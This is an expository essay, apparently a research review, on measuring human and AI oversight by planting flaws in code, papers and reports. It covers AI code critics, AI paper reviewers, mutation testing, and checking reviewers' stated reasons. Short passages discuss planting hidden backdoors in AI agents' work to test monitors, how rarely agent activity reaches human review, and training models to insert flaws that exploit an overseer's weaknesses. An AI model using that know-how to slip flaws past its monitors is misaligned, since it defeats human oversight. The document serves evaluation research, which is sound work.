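A bug inserted into a function that no other part of a program calls doesn't change how the program behaves. If the task was to write a program that gives correct results, a reviewer who passes it is right. But if the task was to write code that other people will maintain, the bug is a small but real defect, because it could cause errors for whoever uses that function next. The experimenter therefore has to settle the standard before inserting anything. To guard against the equivalent problem in experiment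 designs, Ebadian and colleagues discarded an edit if a researcher could run one experiment that was faithful to both the original and the edited version.

A defect can also be real but impossible to detect with the information the evaluator has. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI code review on small programs with one planted bug each. The AI reviewer caught all five familiar bugs in every run. For bugs that were wrong only by an industry's conventions, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One example was an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 days instead of the actual number of days. If the reviewer hasn't been told the convention, missing such a bug shows a lack of information rather than poor judgement. To avoid this problem, Ebadian and colleagues kept only flaws that a reader could detect from the text itself.

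The argument is weakest when an edit removes an older error. Suppose a report subtracts a cost it should have added. Someone who assumes the report is right flips the sign to create an error, and the total is now correct. Or someone rewrites a paragraph to include a false sample size and in doing so deletes an unjustified causal claim. The new paragraph has a different defect from the old one, and it may be better or worse overall.

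An edit makes the report worse "however good the original was" only if the edited passage was right to begin with. The experimenter has to know that it was, but can be ignorant about the rest of the report. Keeping the edit small also helps, because a small edit is less likely to remove something bad by accident. In *Tampered ML*, the typical design is about 1,050 words long and the typical edit changes only 2% of them.

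Many edits to research plans fail because competent people don't agree that the change makes the plan worse. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 pairs. When the reviewers rejected a pair, they mostly agreed that the edit had changed the method, but saw the new method as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem only under assumptions that the text didn't state. After correcting for the many hard cases in their sample, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid.

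Edits that fail to make the answer worse lower the measured detection rate, because a good reviewer has no reason to object to them. If 86% of the edits introduce real flaws, a reviewer who catches 80% of real flaws and never objects to a harmless edit will score 0.86 × 0.80, or about 69%. Harmless edits affect a comparison of two oversight methods less. Both methods are tested on the same proportion of them, which shrinks the difference between their scores by 14% but doesn't reverse it.

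### A trial with 800 reports

Suppose the review team runs the trial on its technical reports. Reviewers working alone read 400 reports, and reviewers with the critic read another 400. In each group, 200 reports contain an inserted flaw and 200 are originals.

| | Tampered reports flagged | Original reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Reviewers with the critic | 130 of 200 (65%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

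If the edits are valid, every tampered report is flawed, so 40% and 65% are detection rates and the critic has raised detection by 25 percentage points. Half the width of the 95% interval around that gain is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5 points, so the interval runs from roughly 15.5 to 34.5 points. Luck alone is a poor explanation of a gain that size. The formula treats the verdicts as independent, however. If ten reviewers had judged 40 reports each, some of the variation would come from their personal habits and the true interval would be wider.

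The right-hand column gives the false alarm rate only if all the originals were sound, which nobody knows. The rise from 15% to 25% with the critic could reflect more false alarms or better detection of errors already in the originals. Suppose that 40 of the 200 originals in each arm contain a serious error of their own. Reviewers alone might catch 10 of those and wrongly flag 20 of the 160 sound reports, for a total of 30 flags. Reviewers with the critic might catch 30 and wrongly flag the same number of sound reports, for a total of 50. In that case, the false alarm rate is 12.5% in both arms, and the critic has tripled the detection of natural errors.

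The flags on originals are still useful because they estimate how often reviewers would have flagged the tampered reports without the edit. Reports were chosen for tampering at random, so both groups have about as many natural flaws. Reviewers alone flagged 40% of tampered reports and 15% of originals, so the inserted flaws account for about 25 points. With the critic, reviewers flagged 65% and 25%, a difference of 40 points. By this estimate the critic adds 15 points, give or take 12, rather than the 25-point rise in flags on tampered reports. Subtracting the flags on originals avoids giving a critic credit for simply making reviewers more suspicious. If the critic told reviewers to reject everything, they would flag 100% of both groups and the difference would be zero.

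The subtraction misses cases where a reviewer notices the inserted flaw in a report they would have rejected anyway. The team can avoid this by asking reviewers what is wrong with each report and comparing their answers with its record of the inserted flaws.

Whoever runs the test should also consider what to tell reviewers beforehand. Reviewers who know that half the reports contain a planted flaw will probably search harder than usual. Ebadian and colleagues saw something like this in models. On pairs of designs that had proved difficult, just telling a model that one of the two contained a flaw made it better at picking the sound one.

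### Misleading summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Half the reviewers worked alone, while the other half also saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could copy or edit any they agreed with.

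Three kinds of summary and two kinds of reviewer made six conditions. A model wrote some summaries, and a person wrote others honestly. The same person then wrote a misleading version with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, recorded the flaw, and later checked whether the reviewers had found it.

Reviewers who had the model's critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gain has a 95% interval of very roughly 4 to 32 points. The effect is real but its size is uncertain, and even reviewers with critiques missed more than half of the flaws.

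Reviewers working alone found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Reviewers with critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Like the originals in the worked trial, these summaries had no recorded flaws, so the figures don't show whether the extra objections were justified. Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries, which did have recorded flaws, to resolve this ambiguity.

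They also asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every criticism the reviewers made of them. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. Assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the help did more than lower reviewers' standards, though it is limited because the writers were judging criticisms of their own work. The texts were also short enough for a patient person to read in full, which made checking possible but means that reviewers could have managed without the help.

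### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used inserted flaws on a much larger scale to train and test their code critic. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote a review comment explaining it, as if they had just caught it in someone else's work.

The contractors also had to try to insert bugs that an existing version of the critic would miss at least once in three runs. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They twice replaced the critic with a stronger version during the months of data collection. Selecting flaws this way makes the test harder, but the resulting catch rate no longer describes the flaws people would insert without such a rule.

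The recorded explanations let raters score a critique on whether it mentioned a particular bug, a measure the paper calls critique-bug inclusion. Raters saw four critiques side by side without knowing who had written them, and scored each from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). They agreed with one another much more on this question than on broader ones, such as whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a recorded bug to refer to.

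Ordinary ChatGPT, without the critic's special training, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse.

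Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a person had already caught, the figure was 63%. (How far inserted bugs resemble natural ones is a large question, and these two figures are a first sign that the choice matters.)

Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the inserted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this tradeoff, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest score, which combined a model's estimate of quality with a bonus for every comment. With a larger bonus, the critic found more of the real problems and invented more false ones. The researchers say they don't know which setting is best for training a model. If a study reports only the share of inserted flaws caught, the setting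 that produces the longest list will always look best.

Reviewers who started from the critic's draft did better on this trade-off than the critic alone did at any setting. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering. Raters preferred these teams' reviews to those of people working alone about 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues worked mainly with code that was known to contain a bug, so they had no matching group of untouched answers. But one of their side experiments shows that untouched answers can contain problems too. They ran the critic on a large number of ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When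 people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Someone who assumed the "flawless" answers were sound would have counted all of the critic's objections as false alarms, and would have been wrong about a quarter of them. Still, the second raters had to review about four critiques for each substantial problem they confirmed.

### Current models as reviewers

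Since 2025, most experiments with inserted flaws have tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, and models now insert most of the flaws. In *FLAWS* (2025), two models picked out the main claims of 623 papers and wrote more than 13,000 errors that undermine them. For each error, the model recorded the original text, the new text and an explanation.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best combination caught 71.6% of the errors. It was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inside an open-source program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. The same model caught 59.8% when it received only the whole paper and a request to review it. With the program, it caught 85% of errors in experimental design but only 47% of small changes to formulas.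 A commercial review service caught 26.5%, though it aims to give authors a short list of priorities rather than a complete list of problems.

The researchers checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged that 33 were real errors, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. The true detection rate may therefore be somewhat higher than 71.6%.

The best system in Litvak's test on psychology papers did about equally well. His first attempt at the test failed because the models found nearly everything, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper he deleted the details of the study's preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and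 published the one that worked. But no sentence in the edited paper is wrong, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by thinking of what should be there.

Catch rates from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on which flaws were planted, which models were used and how catches were scored. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewers caught only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. That reviewer ran on a small model, and an error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness.

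The study by Zubeldia and colleagues is closest to the full trial because it includes untouched copies. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and put up to four errors in each of the others, at most one each in the citations, the mathematics, the numerical results and the general argument. The errors had three grades of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. The study used 357 errors and twelve AI reviewers in total.

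On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, did best, catching 70.6% of the errors (95% interval of about ±6 points). On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 81.1%, and Skepthical caught slightly fewer. Most reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, as expected if the errors were graded meaningfully.

This kind of test is most useful when two reviewers differ in only one respect. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, twice on the same 15 astrophysics papers, with the same model and tools. It caught 28.8% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61.0% when given long, detailed instructions. With the short request it just read the paper and replied, while with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers. The researchers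 could tell that the instructions mattered without knowing how good the papers were.

Skepthical had a similar advantage on citation errors in astrophysics. It caught 46.7% of them, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical's design requires it to read the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but it never did.

Counting every flag on an untouched paper as a false alarm would be misleading. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues had other models and some calculation software check each flag, and these judged only about three to be clearly false. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on untouched papers were clearly false.

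The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that are wrong, which differs from a false alarm rate. The figure also depends on the judges, which were mostly AI models and could call a flag ambiguous. The checks found mathematical objections false much more often than the rest, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Evaluators find it much easier to compare two versions than to judge one alone, as Ebadian and colleagues found when they tested models both ways. Real overseers nearly always have only one version. When models saw both designs in a pair and were asked which was sounder, Opus 5, an Anthropic model, picked the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. If each presentation counts separately, so that guessing gives 50%, the strongest models were right 86% to 88% of the time. When models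 scored each design alone, out of 100, Opus 5 was still the best, but it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would again give 50%. The researchers had already removed the pairs that models found easy, so these figures are better evidence of the difference between the two tasks than of how well models judge research in general.

The recent studies of scientific papers measure how well AI systems review by themselves, but the team with the technical reports wants to know whether its human reviewers do better with an AI critic. The evidence on that is thinner and less encouraging than the two OpenAI studies suggest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written code reviews found more minor problems than developers without them, but no more of the serious ones. They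 were also neither faster nor more confident. The reviews had drawn their attention to the places the AI had commented on. If the team's reviewers react similarly, a trial with minor inserted flaws would make the critic look useful, and the team would have to insert serious flaws to find out that it isn't.

An organisation can also use inserted flaws to test its whole system of checks at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of their AI agents and measure the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human staff catch. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At that rate, even skilled reviewers will hardly ever see a flaw that the monitors miss.

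## Do inserted flaws stand for real ones?

The review team wants a critic that finds the errors AI systems actually make in technical reports, but its trial only measures how well the critic finds errors that people added. A critic can do well on added errors and poorly on real ones for several reasons. An edit may leave traces that let people or models notice the tampering without understanding what is wrong. Inserted flaws may differ from natural ones in kind or in how hard they are to find. People also can't insert flaws they can't conceive of, so a trial won't include any.

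Traces left by inserting flaws make an oversight method look better than it is. Differences in kind or difficulty between inserted and real flaws can make it look better or worse. The method's score carries no information about flaws that nobody can conceive of.

### Traces of the edit

McAleese and colleagues checked their inserted bugs for traces by training discriminators, models that read a piece of code and predict whether someone has tampered with it. They trained these on pairs of good and bad code, plus a lot of code from other sources to make them as accurate as possible. Half of the test examples contained an inserted bug, and small models struggled to tell which ones. If the contractors had left an obvious sign, such as a formatting habit, even a small model should have learned to spot it.

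Larger discriminators did better, which is harder to interpret. A large model may understand the bug, as a good overseer should, or it may pick up traces of the insertion that are too faint for a small model. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but adding harmless edits to the test could.

Another result suggests that the critics did not depend on the same cues as the discriminators. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, even though whatever the discriminator had learned about tampered code was misleading in those cases. This doesn't entirely rule out that traces of tampering helped the critics, since a different trace might have drawn a critic's attention to the right line.

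### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had caught

To compare inserted bugs with natural ones, McAleese and colleagues assembled a second set of programs containing mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. For each program, a human rater had given the answer a low score and described a clear problem. When people reviewed both sets, they wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the natural bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. A reviewer's catch rate on inserted bugs may therefore understate their catch rate on natural ones.

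But the natural bugs in this comparison are a biased sample, because a person had already found every one of them. The sample excludes the bugs that people miss, which are the ones they need a critic to find. The comparison shows that the inserted bugs were harder than the natural bugs people catch, but they could still be easier than the ones people miss.

The difference in kind also affected what the critic learned. Relative to ordinary ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An evaluator who scored it only on inserted bugs would hardly have noticed these omissions. On natural bugs, the critic's reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's until the researchers added a search procedure that produced longer reviews.

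The comparison with ChatGPT was a little unfair because ChatGPT had received more training overall. Compared with a version that had a similar amount of training, the critic found more of the natural bugs, and more of its objections were correct. So the skill it learned mostly from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, but unevenly.

Uneven skills matter when the mix of flaws in a trial differs from the mix in real work. Suppose every serious error in a technical report is either a local slip, such as a wrong number, or a flaw in the reasoning. The team is choosing between two critics:

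| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Local slips caught | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning flaws caught | 10% | 40% |
| Score in a trial where 90% of inserted flaws are slips | 73% | 58% |
| Share of real errors caught if half are slips | 45% | 50% |

Critic A scores 15 points higher in the trial, but critic B would catch more of the real errors. In general, let $d_k$ be the detection rate for flaws of kind $k$, $w_k$ the share of inserted flaws of that kind, and $q_k$ the share of natural flaws of that kind. The trial measures $\sum_k w_k d_k$, while the team wants to know $\sum_k q_k d_k$. If a study reports detection rates by kind, readers can calculate the second sum for whatever mix they expect. They still have to assume that inserted and natural flaws of the same kind are equally hard to find.

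### What software testing found

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They want to know how many bugs a test suite (a set of automatic checks) would catch, but nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. So they create mutants, copies of the program that each have one small mechanical change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign or a deleted statement. The share of mutants that a suite catches is called its mutation score.

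Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and with faults inserted by hand. Developers and researchers had found the 38 real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines written at the European Space Agency. Ten people had written the hand-inserted faults for seven much smaller programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests.

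On the program Space, the test suites caught an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults, a difference too small to matter in practice. On the smaller programs, their detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-inserted faults than for mutants. A single test caught a real fault in Space 14% of the time on average, but a hand-inserted fault in the other programs only 3.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that mutants resemble real faults and that faults people invent are too hard to detect.

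The invented faults were probably harder to find than the real ones because of how people selected them. They discarded about 38% of the original suggestions because too many tests caught them. However, only one program in the study had real faults, so some of the difference could come from the programs. OpenAI's contractors also made their inserted bugs harder to find than the natural ones by looking for bugs that the critic sometimes missed.

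Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more real bugs. They searched the histories of five large Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and found 1,179. They kept the 357 for which they could reproduce the bug and separate its fix from unrelated changes. For each bug, they had a suite of the developers' tests that missed it and a nearly identical suite with one new or improved test that caught it. If mutants can stand in for real bugs, the suite that catches the bug should also catch more mutants.

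For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that caught the real bug also raised the suite's mutation score, which is the share of inserted flaws the suite detects. Some of this agreement arose because the extra test made the suite run more of the program. The score rose in 94% of the comparisons where the test reached new code, and in 59% of those where it didn't.

For the other 95 bugs, the suite that caught the real bug caught no additional mutants. The researchers thought stronger or additional kinds of mechanical change could deal with 32 of them. For the remaining 63, about one in six of all the bugs, they saw no obvious change that would help. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. In another, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which can fail when the product is outside the range the computer can store.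 Similarly, a critic that is good at catching small slips in a calculation might be poor at noticing that a report used the wrong method.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real bug. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites catch more inserted flaws and more real bugs. In their experiments on Java and C programs, the correlation between mutation score and catching the real bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites varied in size. Among suites of the same size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

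They traced the weak correlation to irrelevant mutants. For half of the real bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost identically, meaning nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the real bug, so the score mostly reflected the other 99%. Still, for most of the bugs, the tenth of suites with the highest mutation scores did significantly better than random suites of the same size. In those cases, the average gain was 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs.

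Just and several co-authors replied two years later in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that experimenters should not hold the size of a suite fixed. Developers who write tests to catch more mutants end up with larger suites, and in practice nobody can build a small suite with a very high score. Random suites of a fixed size are therefore a poor guide to the suites people would actually build. They agree that size matters for cost, and their method accounts for it without fixing it in advance. The dispute is largely about which comparison is useful, so both sets of correlations can be right.

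The same question arises for critics, because a longer critique is more likely to mention any given bug, inserted or natural. If several critics rank the same on inserted flaws as on natural ones, length alone could explain it. The evaluator can test this by also comparing critics that make the same number of comments. Chen and colleagues' objection is weaker here, because an experimenter can directly adjust how much a critic writes, as McAleese and colleagues did with their bonus for each comment. If the rankings no longer agree at equal length, scores on the inserted flaws mostly reflected how much each critic writes.

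### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have used inserted errors to test human peer reviewers. In a study of reviewers for the BMJ, researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers were reports of randomised trials, and the researchers had removed the original authors' names.

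The reviewers caught about 30% of the major errors. The inserted errors don't have to be very realistic to show that reviewers miss most major errors, because natural errors would have to be about 1.7 times as easy to catch before reviewers caught half of them. Realism matters much more when comparing two critics that score 65% and 60%, since a small change in the mix of errors could reverse their order.

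*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of natural flaws, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. That is close to the figure for inserted errors and supports the same general conclusion. But reporting deficiencies are usually omissions and most inserted errors are not, so the two figures don't show that inserted and natural errors are equally hard to find.

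AI reviewers have trouble with missing information too, as the deletions in Litvak's test showed. Authors often leave things out, so a benchmark made only of false statements would overstate how well AI reviewers perform.

The recent tests of AI reviewers also show how much the experimenter controls the difficulty of inserted errors. Litvak made his test harder when models did too well on it, and Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that models found easy. These choices are sensible because a test that every system passes can't rank the systems. But they mean that a catch rate describes one reviewer on one set of errors, and is not an estimate of the share of errors in published papers that the reviewer would find.

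Nguyen and colleagues judged that most of the inserted errors they sampled were real. This supports the claim that the edits made the papers worse, but it doesn't show that scientists, or AI systems writing papers, make errors of that kind. Their best reviewer was far better at catching errors in experimental design than at catching small changes to formulas, so its overall score would change a good deal with the mix of error types.

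### Flaws that nobody thought to insert

Suppose everyone on the review team believes that a certain sensor is accurate, including the person who inserts the flaws. That person may change numbers, delete controls and exaggerate conclusions, but won't think to add a claim that relies on the sensor without justification. An AI system that also treats the sensor as accurate may make this error in every report, and the trial would never test for it.

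The effect on the result depends on how common such flaws are. If they make up a share $u$ of all serious flaws, and the oversight method catches a share $D$ of the rest, then it catches between $(1-u)D$ and $(1-u)D + u$ of all serious flaws. With $D = 0.65$ and $u = 0.2$, the range is 52% to 72%. The lower end is more plausible for human reviewers, because people seldom notice a kind of mistake they can't conceive of. A critic that doesn't share their beliefs might do better.

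Nobody can measure $u$ directly. The 63 bugs with no matching mutation are a partial analogy, since they show how much a fixed list of edits can leave out. But developers had found and understood all of those bugs, so they could have inserted similar ones by hand. To include flaws that nobody has thought of, an evaluator needs a way to establish that an answer is wrong without knowing why.

### Programs that failed their tests

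Running a program on a set of test cases can reveal a bug even if no one has thought of it, because a wrong output is enough to show that the program is wrong. McAleese and colleagues used this method in the experiment that Leike later called the real test of their critic.

They had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition-style programming problems many times each. They paired attempts that passed the test cases with attempts that failed, and gave contractors twenty minutes to pick the correct program in each pair. The gain was small enough to be noise. Leike describes the result as a "resounding maybe", while the paper calls the results "broadly negative".

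This is the most informative experiment OpenAI ran on its critic. The discriminators could only detect traces of editing, and the comparison with natural bugs used only bugs that a person had already caught. In this experiment, the model made the mistakes while trying to solve the problem, so there were no edits to detect, and nobody had to think of the mistakes in advance. The experiment also measures whether people reach the right verdict. Elsewhere, McAleese and colleagues assume that people who catch more bugs will give better ratings for training, and they note that a critic could also introduce new biases into those ratings.

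However, the result is weak evidence against critics in general. The researchers used an early critic without the search procedure that later improved its reviews. They also suspect that the contest was uneven, because ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The researchers had to choose unusually hard problems, which ChatGPT rarely solved, to find ones that people couldn't judge easily. The critic, a model of similar ability, couldn't find the naturally occurring bugs in the failed attempts.

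Small gains are also hard to detect in this kind of experiment. If people choose correctly about 60% of the time, distinguishing an observed gain of five points from zero takes roughly 740 judgements per group, or about 250 hours of work at twenty minutes each. In 2024, Leike said he hoped that repeating the experiment with a critic built on a better model would show a clearer effect, and models have improved a lot since then.

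The review team can't run this test on its reports, because a report's conclusions have no test cases. But it can look for evidence from tasks where both kinds of test are possible. If critics that catch more inserted bugs also help people pick the working program, the team has some reason to trust a trial with inserted flaws on its own reports. In OpenAI's experiments, the critic clearly caught more inserted bugs, but any improvement in people's verdicts was too small to detect.

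### Letting the model insert the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which they think would plausibly produce code closer to what an AI assistant normally writes. Leike suggests using models for a different reason, which is that the flaws must be subtle enough that people have trouble finding them. He says people could also write the flaws if the experimenter discarded any that other people detected. But discarding those flaws is the same kind of selection that made the invented software faults harder to find than real ones.

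Leike warned that a model may recognise the kind of flaw that models write on request. The trial would then count a success that could never happen with a natural error. The risk is greatest when the same model inserts the flaws and helps find them. Using two different models reduces the risk, though models from different developers may have similar habits. An experimenter can also have the inserting model rewrite the same passage in the reports without inserted flaws, keeping its meaning, so that both versions are in that model's style.

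A model that adds a mistake on request generally knows it is a mistake, but it fails to notice many of its natural errors. Asking a model to insert flaws may therefore reproduce its writing style, which is easier to match, but not its weaknesses. Flaws that a model inserts deliberately are better stand-ins for the errors of a model that knowingly misleads its overseers than for honest mistakes.

In his 2024 talk, Leike proposed going further and training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This would give developers a much harder test, and the models would look for a particular overseer's weaknesses instead of relying on flaws that someone happens to think of. The catch rate would then describe performance against an opponent, so it could be far lower than the rate for ordinary errors. Someone also has to confirm that each flaw is real before the training can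 reward it, which again excludes flaws that nobody can recognise.

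## Checking the stated reason for a flaw

Reviewers in a trial with inserted flaws can flag a tampered report for a bad reason, such as a misread table or a guess. If they also have to state what is wrong, someone else can check whether the report has that flaw.

The same check is useful before the trial begins. A second person can use the recorded reason for each inserted flaw to confirm that the edit made the report worse. Leike told Filan that this lets an experimenter trust that the flawed version is worse, because one stated reason is much easier to verify.

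### Verdict accuracy and reason accuracy

Verdict accuracy is how often an evaluator correctly judges an answer to be flawed or sound. Reason accuracy is how often an evaluator who correctly judges an answer to be flawed also names a flaw the answer actually has.

In the review team's trial, reviewers with the critic flagged 130 of the 200 tampered reports. Suppose the team now reads their comments and sorts them:

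| What the reviewers named | Reports |
|---|---|
| The inserted flaw | 90 |
| Another real flaw | 25 |
| A flaw that is not there | 15 |

All 130 verdicts were right, because every tampered report is flawed. The reviewers named a real flaw in 115 cases, so their reason accuracy is 115/130, or about 88%. The other 15 verdicts were right by luck. In real work, the report writers would waste time on a problem that doesn't exist and leave the actual error in place.

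The 25 comments about other real flaws take the most work to score, because nobody has a record of those flaws and someone has to check each comment against the report. For the inserted flaw, the team only has to compare a comment with its record, as OpenAI's raters did for inserted bugs. Many studies skip checking the other comments and count only the recorded flaw, which makes a good reviewer look worse.

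Checking reasons also makes the trial more precise. Suppose reviewers working alone named the inserted flaw in 60 of their 200 tampered reports (30%), and reviewers with the critic named it in 90 of 200 (45%). The critic adds 15 points, the same as the earlier estimate that subtracted flags on the originals. But the margin of error falls from 12 points to about 9, because the estimate no longer depends on the originals.

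The team can also check the reasons for flags on the original reports to learn whether the rise from 30 to 50 came from false alarms or natural errors. If 30 of the 50 comments describe a real error, the critic is finding errors that nobody planted.

### Why a reason can be easier to check

A reviewer needs to point to only one flaw to show that a report is flawed. Computer scientists call evidence a witness if it lets someone confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. For a flawed program, the witness can be an input that produces the wrong output, which anyone can confirm by running the program. For a flawed proof, it can be a false step with a counterexample. If a proof assumes that every continuous function has a slope at every point, $|x|$ is a counterexample because it is continuous but has no slope at zero.

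A witness can also be a source that contradicts the report. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), reviewers open each cited source and confirm that it is the document named, that it supports the exact claim and not just a similar one, and that it is on the list of permitted sources. A reviewer could make much the same checks when a critic cites a source against a report.

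To show that a report is sound, a reviewer would have to establish that it has no flaw anywhere. If $F(x, f)$ means that $f$ is a real flaw in answer $x$, the two claims are

$$\text{flawed: } \exists f\, F(x,f) \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } \forall f\, \neg F(x,f)$$

One example is enough to prove that a report has a flaw, but the claim that it has none covers every possible flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of. Omissions fall in between. To confirm that a report never explains how it chose its sample, someone has to look through the whole report, but they know what they are looking for.

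A confirmed flaw is strong evidence that a report is flawed, but a failed search is usually weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose the team's search finds and confirms a real flaw in a share $D$ of seriously flawed reports, and wrongly confirms a nonexistent flaw in a share $F$ of sound ones. A confirmed flaw then multiplies the odds that the report is flawed by $D/F$, and a failed search multiplies them by $(1-D)/(1-F)$.

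| | Chance of a serious flaw after a confirmed flaw | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Good search ($D$ = 65%, $F$ = 2%) | 96% | 19% |
| Poor search ($D$ = 20%, $F$ = 2%) | 87% | 35% |

Even a poor search gives strong evidence of a serious flaw if it finds one, but if it finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw stays close to 40%. The strength of the evidence from a confirmed flaw depends mostly on $F$, which the team can estimate by testing how often people accept false objections. How much a failed search should lower the chance of a flaw depends on $D$ for real flaws, which nobody knows.

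A failed search can be strong evidence if it covers everything, as when someone tries all hundred possible inputs to a program. Few searches are that complete. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* who grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers were treating an incomplete search as a complete one.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Judging the Justification* (2026) includes a simple example of a correct verdict given for a wrong reason. An AI judge compared the same two responses twice and correctly preferred response A both times. Response B contained a conversion error that led to the answer "about 5 minutes". In one judgement, the judge identified the error and used it as the main evidence. In the other, it called the five-minute answer correct and preferred A largely for its presentation.

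To measure how often this happens, researchers need experts to write down what is wrong with each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five sets of such data:

- medical exam questions, with answers in which a model had made its own mistakes
- graduate-level science questions, with misleading solutions that experts wrote or revised
- problems from mathematics and related fields, with errors that a model inserted and people reviewed
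- programming problems, with arguments for and against a proposed program
- arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, in which experts marked individual sentences as correct or flawed

They gave models two tasks. In the match task, the model decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, the model has to identify the error in a flawed solution, and another model judges whether its explanation agrees with the expert's. The results for five models from 2024 and early 2025 show how far apart the two abilities can be:

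| Model | Flawed medical answers flagged | Error identified | Flawed science solutions flagged | First error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 96% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 92% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 36% | 96% | 53% |
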